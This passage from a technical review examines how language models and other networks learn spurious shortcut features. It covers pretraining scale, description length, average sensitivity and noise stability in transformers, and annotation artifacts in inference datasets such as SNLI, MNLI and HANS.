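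In text generation, counterexamples can make a habit less frequent without eliminating it. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examines the language model Tülu 3, which tends to add "I hope it is correct" when it answers maths questions in two parts. The phrase came from one subset of the fine-tuning data, and the model never used it when the training data didn't include it. Adding examples of the same kind with the phrase removed made the model use it less often, while adding more examples with the phrase had the opposite effect. Because the model is learning a probability, there is no obvious threshold like the 0.1% in the symbol task.

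### How much pretraining it takes

Pretraining may decide which feature is easier for a model. To test how much pretraining this takes, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, pretrained 12 RoBERTa models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They compared these with the public RoBERTa-base model, whose pretraining text they estimated at 30 billion words.

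Their test set pairs four linguistic features with five surface features, which gives 20 tasks. The linguistic features include whether the main verb ends in "-ing" and whether the sentence has an irregular past-tense verb. The surface features include whether the sentence contains "the", whether it is in title case, and how long it is. The two features in a pair always agree in training and always disagree in testing, so each test sentence has exactly one of them, and a model that requires both can't score well. The test sentences also come from different templates than the training sentences, which makes it harder to succeed by memorising.

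The score is a correlation between the model's answers and the linguistic feature. It is 1 if the model always follows the linguistic feature and −1 if it always follows the surface feature. Warstadt and colleagues also replaced 10, 30 or 100 of the 10,000 training sentences (0.1%, 0.3% or 1%) with counterexamples.

| Pretraining words | Counterexamples needed before most models follow the linguistic feature |
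|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 1% |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Close to 0%, but mixed |

The models with little pretraining had already learned most of the linguistic features. When Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned models on one feature at a time, nearly all did close to perfectly, though those pretrained on less than 100 million words had trouble recognising adjectives and one type of verb construction. A model pretrained on 10 million words could learn most of these features when nothing else predicted the label, but still ignore them when a surface feature also predicted it. So models need much less text to represent a linguistic feature than to prefer it over a surface feature.

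Even when the presence of the word "the" matched the label in every training example, RoBERTa-base usually followed the linguistic feature instead. None of the other models did this. The result is direct evidence that a sufficiently pretrained model can disregard a single word that predicts the label perfectly.

This result doesn't generalise to every surface feature. RoBERTa models relied on title case much more strongly than on the linguistic features, while most of them did not use sentence length even when the training data contained no counterexamples. Overall, RoBERTa-base still relied on the surface feature much of the time.

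The comparison also has no models trained on between 1 billion and 30 billion words, the range that matters most. The only model at the top end differs from the rest in more than the amount of training text. Its pretraining text included news and web pages as well as books and Wikipedia, and Warstadt and colleagues considered smaller networks for the smaller corpora. The trend from 1 million to 1 billion words is better supported because it is based on three models at each corpus size, trained on similar text.

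Later results with the same test suggest that a model's preference depends on more than the amount of pretraining text. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports on a competition to pretrain models on small corpora. Most entries preferred surface features, but ELC-BERT, which has a modified architecture, had high positive scores on average, sometimes well above the much larger Llama 2's. More text usually helped, though not for every model or pair of features.

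### What changes as the data grow

Lovering and colleagues varied the rate of counterexamples but kept the training set the same size. The compression account of Marty and colleagues predicts that size matters too. More data should at first lead a model to learn the robust rule instead of a shortcut, and later perhaps an elaborate but unreliable rule instead of the robust one.

To test this, Marty and colleagues had to measure L, the number of bits needed to describe a rule. They shuffled all but one feature so that only that feature predicted the label, trained networks on this data, and used the same block-by-block code as Voita and Titov. L is the part of the code length that comes from not having learned the feature yet, which is the area between the learning curve and its final level. They then calculated the dataset size at which the rule needing the fewest total bits should change,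 and checked when real networks switched rules.

The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. Each digit was red or green, and the images were divided into two groups that differed in which colour went with digits of 5 or more. In the first experiment, one group made up 75% of the images, so colour alone gave the right answer 75% of the time, while the digit's shape always did. Networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and on shape when trained on more, as the account predicts.

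The second experiment tested the less familiar half of the prediction. Marty and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels, so shape could predict the label with only 85% accuracy, and made the two groups equally common, so colour alone was useless. They also added a strip of black and white pixels to the edge of each image, drawn from a list of 50 random patterns for each group. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could work out the group and then read the label from the colour. The networks relied on shape most at intermediate dataset sizes. With more data, they relied on the patterns instead and became less robust.

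Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Networks switched to shape earlier when colour was less reliable, and switched away from shape later when there were more patterns. They moved gradually from one feature to another, whereas the theory predicts abrupt switches because it considers only rules that use separate features. The networks were also small (two hidden layers of 256 units) and had no pretraining. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining shortens the description of the robust rule before fine-tuning, which would fit the finding that RoBERTa needs fewer counterexamples the more text it is pretrained on.

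Nobody seems to have tested the account on the symbol sequences, but the published MDL values can serve as rough estimates of L. If 0.1% of the 200,000 sequences are counterexamples, prediction errors add about 2,100 bits to the total for a rule based only on the symbol 2. "Contains 1" takes no more bits to describe than "contains 2", so switching to it reduces the total. "First equals last" takes about 397,000 more bits to describe. Even with 50% counterexamples, the errors from relying on the symbol 2 add only about 138,000 bits, so the account predicts that the network will never switch to "first equals last". The network did not switch, although overfitting inflates the 397,000 figure.

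The account also implies that the difference between the two MDL values matters, rather than the ratio that Lovering and colleagues emphasise, because both values are description lengths in bits. They reported both measures, and in the final version the difference predicts the average F-score better than the ratio for BERT (0.96 against 0.79), T5 (0.73 against 0.57) and GPT-2 (0.78 against 0.73), and about equally well for RoBERTa (0.81 against 0.83).

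## Transformers and rules that depend on few tokens

Unlike description length, which depends on the network doing the learning, average sensitivity is a property of the rule itself, so researchers can use it to compare what different kinds of network learn. On strings of bits, transformers favour rules with low average sensitivity. It is less clear how much this preference explains reliance on spurious tokens, which can appear anywhere in a text.

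### Average sensitivity

Suppose a rule f gives a yes-or-no answer for every string of n bits. Its sensitivity at a string is the number of positions where flipping the bit would change the answer. Its average sensitivity, s(f), is the mean of this number over all 2ⁿ strings.

With five bits there are only 32 strings, so we can calculate by hand the average number of single-bit flips that change the answer. If the answer is the first bit, only flipping that bit changes it, so the average is 1. If the answer is whether most of the bits are ones, a single flip can change it only when the string has two or three ones. There are 20 such strings, and three of the five possible flips change the answer in each, so the average is 20 × 3/32 = 1.875. If the answer is parity, meaning whether the number of ones is even, every flip changes it, so the average is 5.

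Dividing by the length gives 0.2, 0.375 and 1, which makes strings of different lengths comparable. A function with random answers scores about 0.5.

A k-sparse function depends on at most k positions. Flipping any other position doesn't change the output, so the sensitivity at every string is at most k, and so is the average sensitivity. The parity of four chosen bits in a 40-bit string reaches this limit, with an average sensitivity of 4, or 0.1 after dividing by the length.

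The converse does not hold. "Contains at least one 1" depends on every position, but on five bits its average sensitivity is only 0.31. All five flips matter in the string of zeros, one matters in each of the five strings with a single 1, and none matters elsewhere. The figure is so low partly because the answer is yes for 31 of the 32 strings. Among rules that answer yes and no equally often, none has an average below 1, and only rules that depend on a single bit reach it. By this measure, reading one fixed position is as simple as a balanced rule can be. (The number of linear pieces would not separate it from majority, because one flat boundary is enough for either.)

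### Transformers against LSTMs on bit strings

In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared transformers with recurrent networks, mainly LSTMs. They started with untrained networks, reasoning that training is more likely to find a function that many weight settings produce. When they drew the weights at random between −10 and 10, most transformers had very low sensitivity on 20-bit strings. The LSTMs' sensitivity was much higher, though still below that of random functions. With commonly used initial weights, both had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was somewhat lower.

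They also tested whether networks with random weights computed parity. On five-bit strings, about one in 30,000 LSTMs did, but none of 10 million transformers did.

To see how training changes sensitivity, they labelled 1,000 random 40-bit strings by coin toss and trained transformers and LSTMs on them until the networks fitted every label. Both became more sensitive during training, but the transformers ended up less sensitive than the LSTMs. The labels follow no rule, so the difference reflects how each kind of network labels strings it has not seen.

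The two kinds of network also succeeded on different tasks:

| Task | Transformers | LSTMs |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of all 40 bits | Struggled even to fit the training data | Learned it easily |
| Parity of 4 bits out of 40 | Learned it | 100% on training data, about 50% on new strings |
| Ten random rules on 5 bits out of 50, with 10% of labels wrong | Learned all ten perfectly | 100% on training data, below 75% on new strings |

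When some training labels were wrong, the transformers' training accuracy on sparse parity levelled off at the share of correct labels, because they had learned the rule without memorising the wrong labels. Some began to memorise them if training continued for much longer. The LSTMs memorised the wrong labels from the start.

One experiment compared the two preferences using a set of 30-bit strings, in which the first bit determined whether the label was the parity of all the bits or of only four. LSTMs learned the full parity and memorised the half of the examples labelled by the four-bit parity. Transformers learned the four-bit parity almost perfectly but failed to learn the full one, so their training accuracy stayed at about 75%.

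Bhattamishra and colleagues say that the low-sensitivity bias may be related to the transformers' success on sparse rules but does not directly explain it. Success also depended on the amount of training data and the size of the problem. Transformers could learn the parity of 4 bits out of 40 from 2,500 examples but memorised when they had only 1,000, and they did not learn the parity of 5 bits out of 100 well.

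Two of their results go against the general picture. When they inserted meaningless symbols at random, so that the relevant bits no longer had fixed positions, transformers did no better than LSTMs. On two sets of film reviews, both kinds of network became more sensitive during training, but the transformers did not end up less sensitive than the LSTMs. These two tests most resemble ordinary text, so the transformers' advantage on fixed-length bit strings may not carry over to it.

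### Why sensitive rules are fragile on long inputs

Transformers can represent parity, but training rarely finds weights that do so for long strings. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved that on long inputs a transformer can compute a highly sensitive function only at a sharp minimum, a setting of the weights where the loss is low but rises steeply if the weights change slightly.

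The reason lies in how attention and layer normalisation work together:

1. Attention averages over all n positions, so flipping one bit typically changes the average by only about 1/n. The effect on the answer fades as the input gets longer.
2. Layer normalisation can restore the effect, because it divides each vector by the standard deviation of its entries. If that number is close to zero, the division magnifies a tiny difference.
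3. For this to happen, the entries must be almost exactly equal. A small random change to the weights is very likely to make them less equal, and the model then loses both the magnification and its sensitivity.

Hahn and Rofin measure sharpness as the average squared change in the output when the weights move a small distance ρ in a random direction. For a model with L layers, width d greater than 12L, and outputs of +1 and −1, they prove that

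sharpness ≥ s(f)/n − L·e^(−Ω(d))

in the limit where the inputs become very long and then ρ becomes very small. The last term shrinks exponentially as the model gets wider. For parity, s(f)/n is 1, so on long enough inputs even a minute change to the weights causes an average squared error of about 1 or more. A model that always output 0 would do as well. For majority and for k-sparse functions, s(f)/n goes to zero as n grows, so the theorem sets no barrier.

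In the same paper's experiments with transformers trained on strings of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness increased with length for parity. For majority and the first bit, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly increased. When a model learned the parity of 25 bits, its sharpness jumped as the loss fell. When the model wrote out the parity of each successive prefix, sharpness stayed low even at lengths of around 300, because each step depends on only a couple of values.

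The theorem applies to models without a causal mask, in the limit of very long inputs, and it describes the shape of the loss, not the path that training takes. It also does little to rank the rules that matter for shortcuts. A rule that depends on one token and a rule that depends on ten are both easy by its standard, so it can't explain why a model would learn the one-token rule instead of the ten-token rule.

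Average sensitivity can also hide differences between inputs. The first-bit rule has an average sensitivity of 1, but no string has a sensitivity of 0. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) proved that almost every setting of a transformer's weights produces many strings of sensitivity 0 once the inputs are long enough, so almost no setting can compute the first-bit rule at every length. Their trained transformers learned the rule reliably at moderate lengths, so the failure may occur only on inputs far longer than anyone would use.

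### Low sensitivity and robustness

Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, extended the sensitivity measure to real data by adding a little random noise to one token's embedding at a time and counting how often the prediction changed. Transformers were less sensitive than LSTMs on language tasks, and less sensitive than three other kinds of network on images. They responded about equally to all tokens, while LSTMs responded more to the most recent ones.

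The transformers were also more robust than convolutional networks on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 photographs, and training them to be less sensitive made them more robust still. For functions of bit strings, low sensitivity provably limits the effect of noise. If each bit keeps its value with probability ρ and is otherwise random, the answer changes with a probability of at most ½(1 − ρ^(S²)), where S is the largest sensitivity at any string. With ρ = 0.9, the limit is 5% when S is 1 and 31% when S is 3.

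A model can have this robustness to random damage and still rely on a shortcut. For example, a classifier that only checks for a date will give the same answer no matter how many of the other words are corrupted.

In a more relevant experiment, Vasudeva and colleagues gave a small attention model two rules that each predicted the label perfectly. They generated artificial texts in which each label had its own marker token, comparable to the date, and its own set of "opinion" words. The marker always matched the label, and so did most of the opinion words in each text. The sensitivities below are divided by text length.

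| | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the marker in each text | 3 | 1 |
| Opinion words for and against the label | 3 and 2 | 12 and 5 |
| Sensitivity of the marker rule | 0 | 0.034 |
| Sensitivity of the opinion rule | 0.288 | 0 |
| Rule the model used | Marker | Opinion words |

To identify which rule the model had learned, the researchers put the wrong label's marker into the test texts. Accuracy fell to 0 in the first dataset but stayed high in the second. The model used the marker only when that gave lower sensitivity. Replacing one of three copies of the marker still leaves two, and replacing one opinion word can't change the majority when the lead is seven.

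But the frequency argument predicts the same outcome. Suppose a plain classifier adds up one weight per token, with all weights starting at zero. After one step of gradient descent, the markers raise the correct label's score in proportion to c², where c is the number of copies. The opinion words raise it in proportion to m²/v, where m is their lead and v is the number of different opinion words for each label (16 in the first dataset, 20 in the second). These values are 9 for the markers and 0.06 for the opinion words in the first dataset, and 1 and 2.45 in the second. The experiment therefore shows that a model can ignore a perfectly predictive marker, but not whether low sensitivity or a stronger gradient is responsible.

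### Noisy inputs and the wrong simple rule

Wrong labels did the transformers little harm on sparse rules, but errors in the inputs can do more harm. Peters and colleagues found this when they computed each label from a clean string and then flipped some of the string's bits before training. They counted a model as successful if it had learned the true rule, which they tested on clean strings.

For parity, and for majority with an odd number of relevant bits, the true rule is also the best predictor on noisy strings. Transformers performed fairly well on both. When the label was the majority value of 5 bits out of 40, the median transformer outperformed the best of 300 LSTMs at modest noise levels.

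For most other rules, a different and usually less sensitive rule predicts the labels better once the noise is high enough. For a random function of many bits and a flip rate of p, the best predictor's average sensitivity is about

(n/π) · arccos(2p(1 − p)/(p² + (1 − p)²)),

compared with n/2 for the true function. At a flip rate of 20%, that is 0.34n. Peters and colleagues generated 3,200 random rules, each of which depended on five to seven bits out of ten. Transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on the noisy strings, but they usually learned the true rule only if it was nearly the same as the best noisy predictor.

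Any learner that minimises its errors would tend to do the same, so these results alone are weak evidence of a simplicity bias. Peters and colleagues therefore looked for a "trap", a case where the two rules are almost equally accurate on noisy data but differ in sensitivity. They chose a rule with eight relevant bits and a flip rate of 20%. The values below follow from their description of the rule.

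| | True rule | Simpler rule |
|---|---|---|
| Number of relevant ones for a "yes" | 3 or 4 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| Average sensitivity | 3.5 | 2.625 |
| Accuracy on noisy strings | 62.0% | 62.4% |

The rules disagree only when the noisy string has exactly two relevant 1s. In 51.8% of those cases the clean string had three or four, so "yes" is a slightly better answer than "no". The simpler rule's advantage amounts to only about 40 of the 10,000 training examples.

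The transformers still moved towards the simpler rule, while the LSTMs memorised the training data. When Peters and colleagues added a loss term that penalised low sensitivity, transformers could learn the true rule, but only when the term had about the right strength. (The paper's abstract describes a penalty on high sensitivity, but the formula penalises low sensitivity.) This result supports their explanation but does not quite prove it, because the added term would also cancel out the simpler rule's small advantage in accuracy.

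It is unclear how much this matters for text. In these experiments, the true rule usually remained the best predictor at flip rates below about 10%, and few datasets have errors in a tenth of their tokens. For the same reason, a model could rely on a date rather than an opinion if errors often garbled the opinion and left the date intact.

### Disturbing every token at once

Average sensitivity considers one change at a time. Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, propose a measure that disturbs the whole input at once. Noise stability compares the output for an input X with the output for a noisy copy Y:

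Stab(f) = E[f(X) · f(Y)]

For continuous inputs, the copy of an input X is Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²)·Z, where Z is fresh random noise and ρ is the correlation between X and Y. The measure therefore works directly on embeddings, whereas average sensitivity was designed for bits.

For bits, we can relate the two measures exactly. Any rule with outputs of +1 and −1 is a weighted sum of parities over groups of positions, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. If W_k is the part of that total that belongs to groups of k positions, then

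average sensitivity = Σ k·W_k  and  noise stability = Σ ρᵏ·W_k.

The table gives both for the five-bit rules, with ρ = 0.5, which means that each bit flips with a probability of one quarter.

| Rule | W₁ | W₃ | W₅ | Average sensitivity | Noise stability | Answer unchanged by the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 75% |
| Majority | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 1.875 | 0.38 | 69% |
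| Parity | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.03 | 52% |

The measures give the same ranking but weight the groups of positions differently. In majority, the group of all five positions accounts for over a third of the average sensitivity but about 1% of the noise stability.

Haris and colleagues argue that average sensitivity also fails to explain how few tokens matter to real language models. In texts of 256 tokens, they used gradients to measure each token's influence on GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma. Between five and ten tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence, while a theorem based on average sensitivity would allow up to 1,024. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the shares add up to one, so at most ten tokens could have a tenth each. Influence was still highly concentrated, since five such tokens would have at least half of the total. The first and last tokens consistently had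 the most. Vasudeva and colleagues found that influence was spread more evenly, though they used different models and counted changed predictions.

Noise stability gave tighter upper bounds than average sensitivity on how much a model depends on large groups of tokens. For RoBERTa, the bound on the weight of the largest groups was 0.02 with noise stability and 0.19 with average sensitivity.

Haris and colleagues also rewarded noise stability during training. A small transformer then needed about 3,300 iterations instead of 4,500 to learn addition modulo 113, and a language model trained on Wikipedia text reached high validation accuracy in about 75% fewer iterations.

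Rewarding noise stability would not necessarily reduce shortcut learning. When the input is random bits and a rule answers yes and no equally often, the rule's noise stability can't exceed ρ, and only a rule that depends on a single bit reaches ρ. Rewarding stability could therefore make a model more likely to rely on one token, unless the better rule can use evidence in many places, as the opinion rule could in the second artificial dataset. None of their training experiments included a spurious feature.

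### What transformers learn first from text

Nobody can write down the true rule for ordinary text and compute its sensitivity. Rende and colleagues instead made copies of a corpus that preserve interactions among tokens only up to a chosen order. An order-two interaction links two tokens, and an order-three interaction links three jointly.

They built the copies with transformers whose attention weights do not depend on the input and whose only nonlinearity between layers is squaring. Each additional layer can multiply together what the previous ones computed, so n layers capture interactions up to order 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1. Two, four and six layers give maximum orders of 3, 9 and 33.

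Rende and colleagues trained these models on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. They then took 620 real stories and repeatedly replaced single tokens with ones that the model predicted, using a standard sampling rule to decide which replacements to keep. After 20 passes, the copy of order three resembled a story over short stretches but had lost most of its grammar, with passages such as "hungry lion the with not could play the ball".

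They then trained an ordinary four-layer masked model on the original stories and tested it on every copy throughout training. Its loss fell at the same rate on all of them until about step 6,000. The loss changed little after step 10,000 on the copy of order three and levelled off after step 30,000 on the copy of order nine, but it was still falling at step 100,000 on the copy of order 33. A small causal model showed the same pattern, with the loss on low-order copies levelling off within 500 steps. Rende and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the Pythia language models learned the frequencies of single tokens before those of pairs.

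The sampling is the weakest point. The copies start from real stories, so they may retain traces of higher-order interactions, which Rende and colleagues say they can't rule out.

For a classifier, we can treat the label as one more token to predict. The link between a single word and the label is then of order two, whether the word is a spurious cue such as a date or a meaningful one such as "wonderful", so both links would be among the first things a model learns. The finding is therefore a reason to expect models to learn single words before combinations such as a negation and the word it reverses, but not to expect them to learn spurious words before meaningful ones.

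*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen et al., 2023) examines how BERT picks up grammar during masked pretraining. At a certain point, some of the model's attention heads abruptly began to link grammatically related words, and its performance on grammar tests improved soon afterwards. Suppressing this pattern throughout training harmed the model's grammar, but suppressing it only briefly produced a better model. Apparently, an early strategy can hold back other useful ones even when it is useful itself.

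The February 2026 paper *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* recommends countering simplicity bias by upsampling (repeating) the examples that a model learns late, because these tend to depend on harder features. Language models fine-tuned this way became better at mathematical reasoning.

In the invented film reviews, the late examples would probably be the 100 positive reviews without a date. If each appeared four times, the date rule's accuracy on the training data would fall from 90% to 69%. But every review with a date would still be positive, so the date would remain a spurious feature.

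### A token that counts wherever it appears

Most of the bit-string results concern rules that depend on fixed positions. A date can appear anywhere in a film review, so the rule "contains a date" depends on every position and is not k-sparse for any small k.

Whether the rule "the review contains a date" has low sensitivity depends on which changes we count. Suppose the reviews are 200 tokens long, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and half of the reviews contain a date, which is a single token. A random replacement removes the date only if it falls on the date's position, and it almost never creates one. If we replace each token in turn with a random one, the average number of positions where the answer changes is ½ × 1 + ½ × 200/50,000, or about 0.5. If we instead count every position where some replacement could change the answer, all 200 positions count in a review without a date.

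| Rule | Random replacements | Any possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| A date anywhere | 0.5 | 100.5 |
| A date in first place | 0.5 | 1 |

Researchers usually measure sensitivity on text with random replacements. By that measure, the rule is about as simple as a fixed-position rule, so a bias towards low sensitivity could favour it. The second count is more relevant to an attacker, who can choose both the token and where to inject it.

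The architecture also suits such a rule, because an attention head can score tokens by their identity alone. If the date scores a and the other n − 1 tokens each score 0, the date gets eᵃ/(eᵃ + n − 1) of the attention. To get half, it needs a score of 5.3 among 200 tokens and 7.6 among 2,000. The same weights work wherever the date is, while a rule about the first token also requires positional information.

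The result of Kövér and colleagues supports the same conclusion for bit strings. Under "contains a 1", every string with two or more ones has sensitivity 0, so their argument against the first-bit rule does not apply to this rule. This comparison assumes layer normalisation without the small constant that prevents division by zero. With the constant, which standard implementations include, they prove that no fixed weights can compute *any* non-constant rule reliably at every length, so neither result is very relevant to a review of 200 tokens.

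The variable-length experiment of Bhattamishra and colleagues is also inconclusive, because the model had to count past meaningless symbols to find the relevant bits, which is harder than recognising a particular token. The closest test is the one with marker tokens and opinion words, where the model's choice depended on how often each appeared.

That test suggests a bias towards low sensitivity can also reduce a model's reliance on a spurious token. Reviewers usually express an opinion in several places, so replacing one word rarely changes the overall verdict, while removing a review's only date always changes the date rule's output. If sensitivity matters in the same way for real text, models should rely more on a date that appears three times in a review than on one that appears once, and more on a date in short reviews than in long ones.

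## Words that predict labels in ordinary datasets

In most of the experiments so far, researchers planted the spurious feature. Ordinary datasets also contain words that predict a label without determining it, though nobody put them there on purpose. Some of these correlations come from the habits of the people who write the examples, and others from chance. Researchers disagree about words such as "amazing", which predict a label because of what they mean.

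### Guessing the label from half of the input

The best-documented cases come from natural language inference, the task in MNLI. Each example pairs a premise with a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, "contradiction" if it can't be, and "neutral" if it might be. To build MNLI and the older dataset SNLI, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. Since the label depends on the premise, nobody should be able to guess it from the hypothesis alone.

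In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on only the words and word pairs in the hypothesis. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI and 53.9% of MNLI's main test set correctly, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

The workers' habits probably explain this. To write an entailment quickly, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". For neutral hypotheses, they added a purpose or a modifier such as "tall" or "sad". For contradictions, they used "nobody", "never" or "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity. "Cat" also became a sign of contradiction, probably because many of the image captions used as premises described dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of these choices, since their sample entailment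 for two dogs running through a field was "There are animals outdoors."

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether stronger models used these cues by splitting the test examples into "easy" ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three inference models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. They conclude that such models rely heavily on the cues. The gap suggests some reliance, but the hypothesis-only classifier gets every hard example wrong by definition, so a model that scores 72.7% on them must also be using the premise.

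Filtering the data can create new cues. If we delete every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels. Replacing crowd workers with language models doesn't solve the problem either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar cues in hypotheses written by language models, and a classifier trained on one model's hypotheses also did well on other models' hypotheses.

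### Overlap between two sentences

Crowd workers also seem to have written entailments by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. Word overlap is therefore also a cue, but it involves many tokens at once.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced the HANS test set in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. In MNLI's training data, they counted 2,158 examples that support the overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it. (Tu and colleagues counted 727 that contradict it, presumably because they used a different matching rule.) About half of the 261 have a negation only in the premise, as in "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model can label these correctly by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the overlap shortcut.

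Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, were all nearly perfect on HANS when the shortcut gave the right answer, but mostly scored below 10% when it gave the wrong one. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", although it could probably tell which noun was the subject. Crowd workers averaged only 76% on HANS, but they did equally well on both labels.

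McCoy and colleagues then enlarged MNLI's training set by about 8% with examples of the same kinds as those in HANS, which largely fixed the problem. But when the added examples included no passive sentences that entail the hypothesis, BERT scored 0% on such sentences. The added passive examples were then all non-entailments, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut from them.

Results from a single trained model may not hold for others. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) found that models with similar MNLI scores ranged from 5% to 55% accuracy on the overlap examples where the shortcut fails.

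### A test for single words

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) extend the criticism of inference datasets to language understanding in general. They argue that no single word should carry any information about the label, and call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. Even "amazing" should not by itself predict a positive review, because it can be negated or used sarcastically.

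They model bias with an imaginary annotator who draws examples from an unbiased source with two labels. If an example contains a certain word and has the "wrong" label, the annotator discards it with probability r and draws again. At first, half of the word's examples have each label. Only a fraction 1 − r of the wrong half survives, so the share with the favoured label becomes

½ / (½ + ½(1 − r)) = 1/(2 − r).

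The formula gives 56% for r = 0.2 and 100% for r = 1. It does not depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more examples from the same annotators does not reduce the bias and only makes it easier to detect.

To detect it, Gardner and colleagues compute a z-statistic for each word and label:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have the label, and p₀ is the share we would expect without bias. SNLI has three equally common labels, so p₀ is 1/3. Suppose a word occurs 1,000 times, and 40% of those occurrences are in examples labeled entailment. The numerator is 0.067 and the denominator 0.0149, so z is about 4.5. If the word occurred only 100 times, the same 40% would give a z of 1.4.

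An unbiased word would reach a z-statistic of 4.5 about four times in a million. But Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words and set the threshold at about 4.96, so that the chance of any false alarm was at most 1%. Our word falls just short of that threshold, and would cross it at about 1,230 occurrences with the same 40% share. If we extend the annotator model to three labels, a 40% share means that annotators discarded a quarter of the word's examples with the other two labels.

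A very large number of SNLI words exceeded the threshold, including some with no obvious connection to a label. "For" and "to" had the highest values for neutral, and "there" had the highest for entailment. Such words are only weakly associated with a label, so rankings by strength of association miss them, but they are so common that the evidence for the association is strong.

The models had learned these associations. Gardner and colleagues fed one-word inputs to a model fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-values with the 50 lowest. The label's average probability was higher for the high group by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, an inference dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was only 2.2 points. One-word inputs are unnatural, so we can't tell from these results how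 often such a word changes the answer for a full sentence. Since z grows with the square root of n, even a negligible bias will have a high z-value in a large enough dataset.

Their account also helps connect these words with average sensitivity. Two randomly collected texts almost never differ by a single word, so a dataset contains little evidence about which one-word changes alter the label. A learner that prefers low sensitivity can then settle on a rule that ignores context. Researchers can supply this evidence by editing examples and relabelling them, but the edits can be biased too. Gardner and colleagues prove, under strong independence assumptions, that edits remove the bias if they change the label half of the time. In a set of yes-or-no questions, edits changed the label 43% of the time for the median word, and almost no biased words remained among the edited questions. In IMDB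 film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews showed about as much bias as the originals.

### Words that match a label by chance

A word can also predict a label without any bias, because a large vocabulary gives many opportunities for coincidence. Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, estimate how often this happens. They consider V vocabulary items that are unrelated to the label, each making up at most a fraction p of the text. An item counts as spurious if the logarithm of its frequency in one class divided by its frequency in the other exceeds a threshold γ. The expected number of spurious items is then at least

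V · (1 − Φ(γ/σ)), with σ² = (1/D)(1/p − 1),

where D is the number of words in the training set and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

Suppose the training set has a million words, half in each class, and 20,000 unrelated items that each occur about 20 times. Then p is 1/50,000 and σ is 0.22. If we call an item spurious when it is at least twice as frequent in positive texts as in negative ones, γ is ln 2, or 0.69, and the formula gives at least 19 items. This bound is very loose because the proof replaces the actual variance with one a quarter as large. With the actual variance, we expect about 1,200 such items, and about the same number that are at least twice as frequent in negative texts.

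A word that occurs in 14 positive and 6 negative texts has a z-score of only 1.8, so it would not stand out in the test of Gardner and colleagues. A classifier can still give the word a weight, and it could misclassify a text that happens to contain several such words.

More data weakens chance correlations, unlike those caused by annotators' habits. With a hundred times as much text, σ would be a tenth as large, and practically none of the 20,000 items would still qualify. But a larger corpus also brings in new rare words, so some chance correlations will always remain.

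Kuleshov and colleagues use this result to explain why they could make text classifiers misclassify text by swapping in synonyms. "Definitely" might happen to be more common than "certainly" in positive reviews, so swapping one for the other would change the classifier's score without changing the meaning. By replacing about 10% of the words, they reduced an LSTM's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 94.7% to 33.2%, while random replacements had almost no effect. The experiment shows that the classifier was fragile, but they did not check whether the words that caused the errors were correlated with the label by chance.

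### Which predictive words are spurious?

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that correlation alone does not make a word spurious. In a dataset whose reviewers happen to like pizza, both content words in "the pizza was amazing" predict a positive label. The review stays positive if we replace "pizza" with "movie", but not if we replace "amazing" with "greasy". Other reviewers might also dislike pizza, but they are unlikely to use "amazing" as a complaint.

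Eisenstein uses a small grammar to show how rarely Gardner and colleagues' condition could hold. Suppose writers of positive and negative reviews each use a negation 10% of the time, as in "wasn't disappointing" or "wasn't delicious". If both kinds of review are equally common, 90% of the sentences that contain a positive adjective are positive, even though nobody has introduced bias. The correlation disappears only if writers negate half of their adjectives. Even then, the label depends on the adjective, so a word can affect the label without predicting it on its own.

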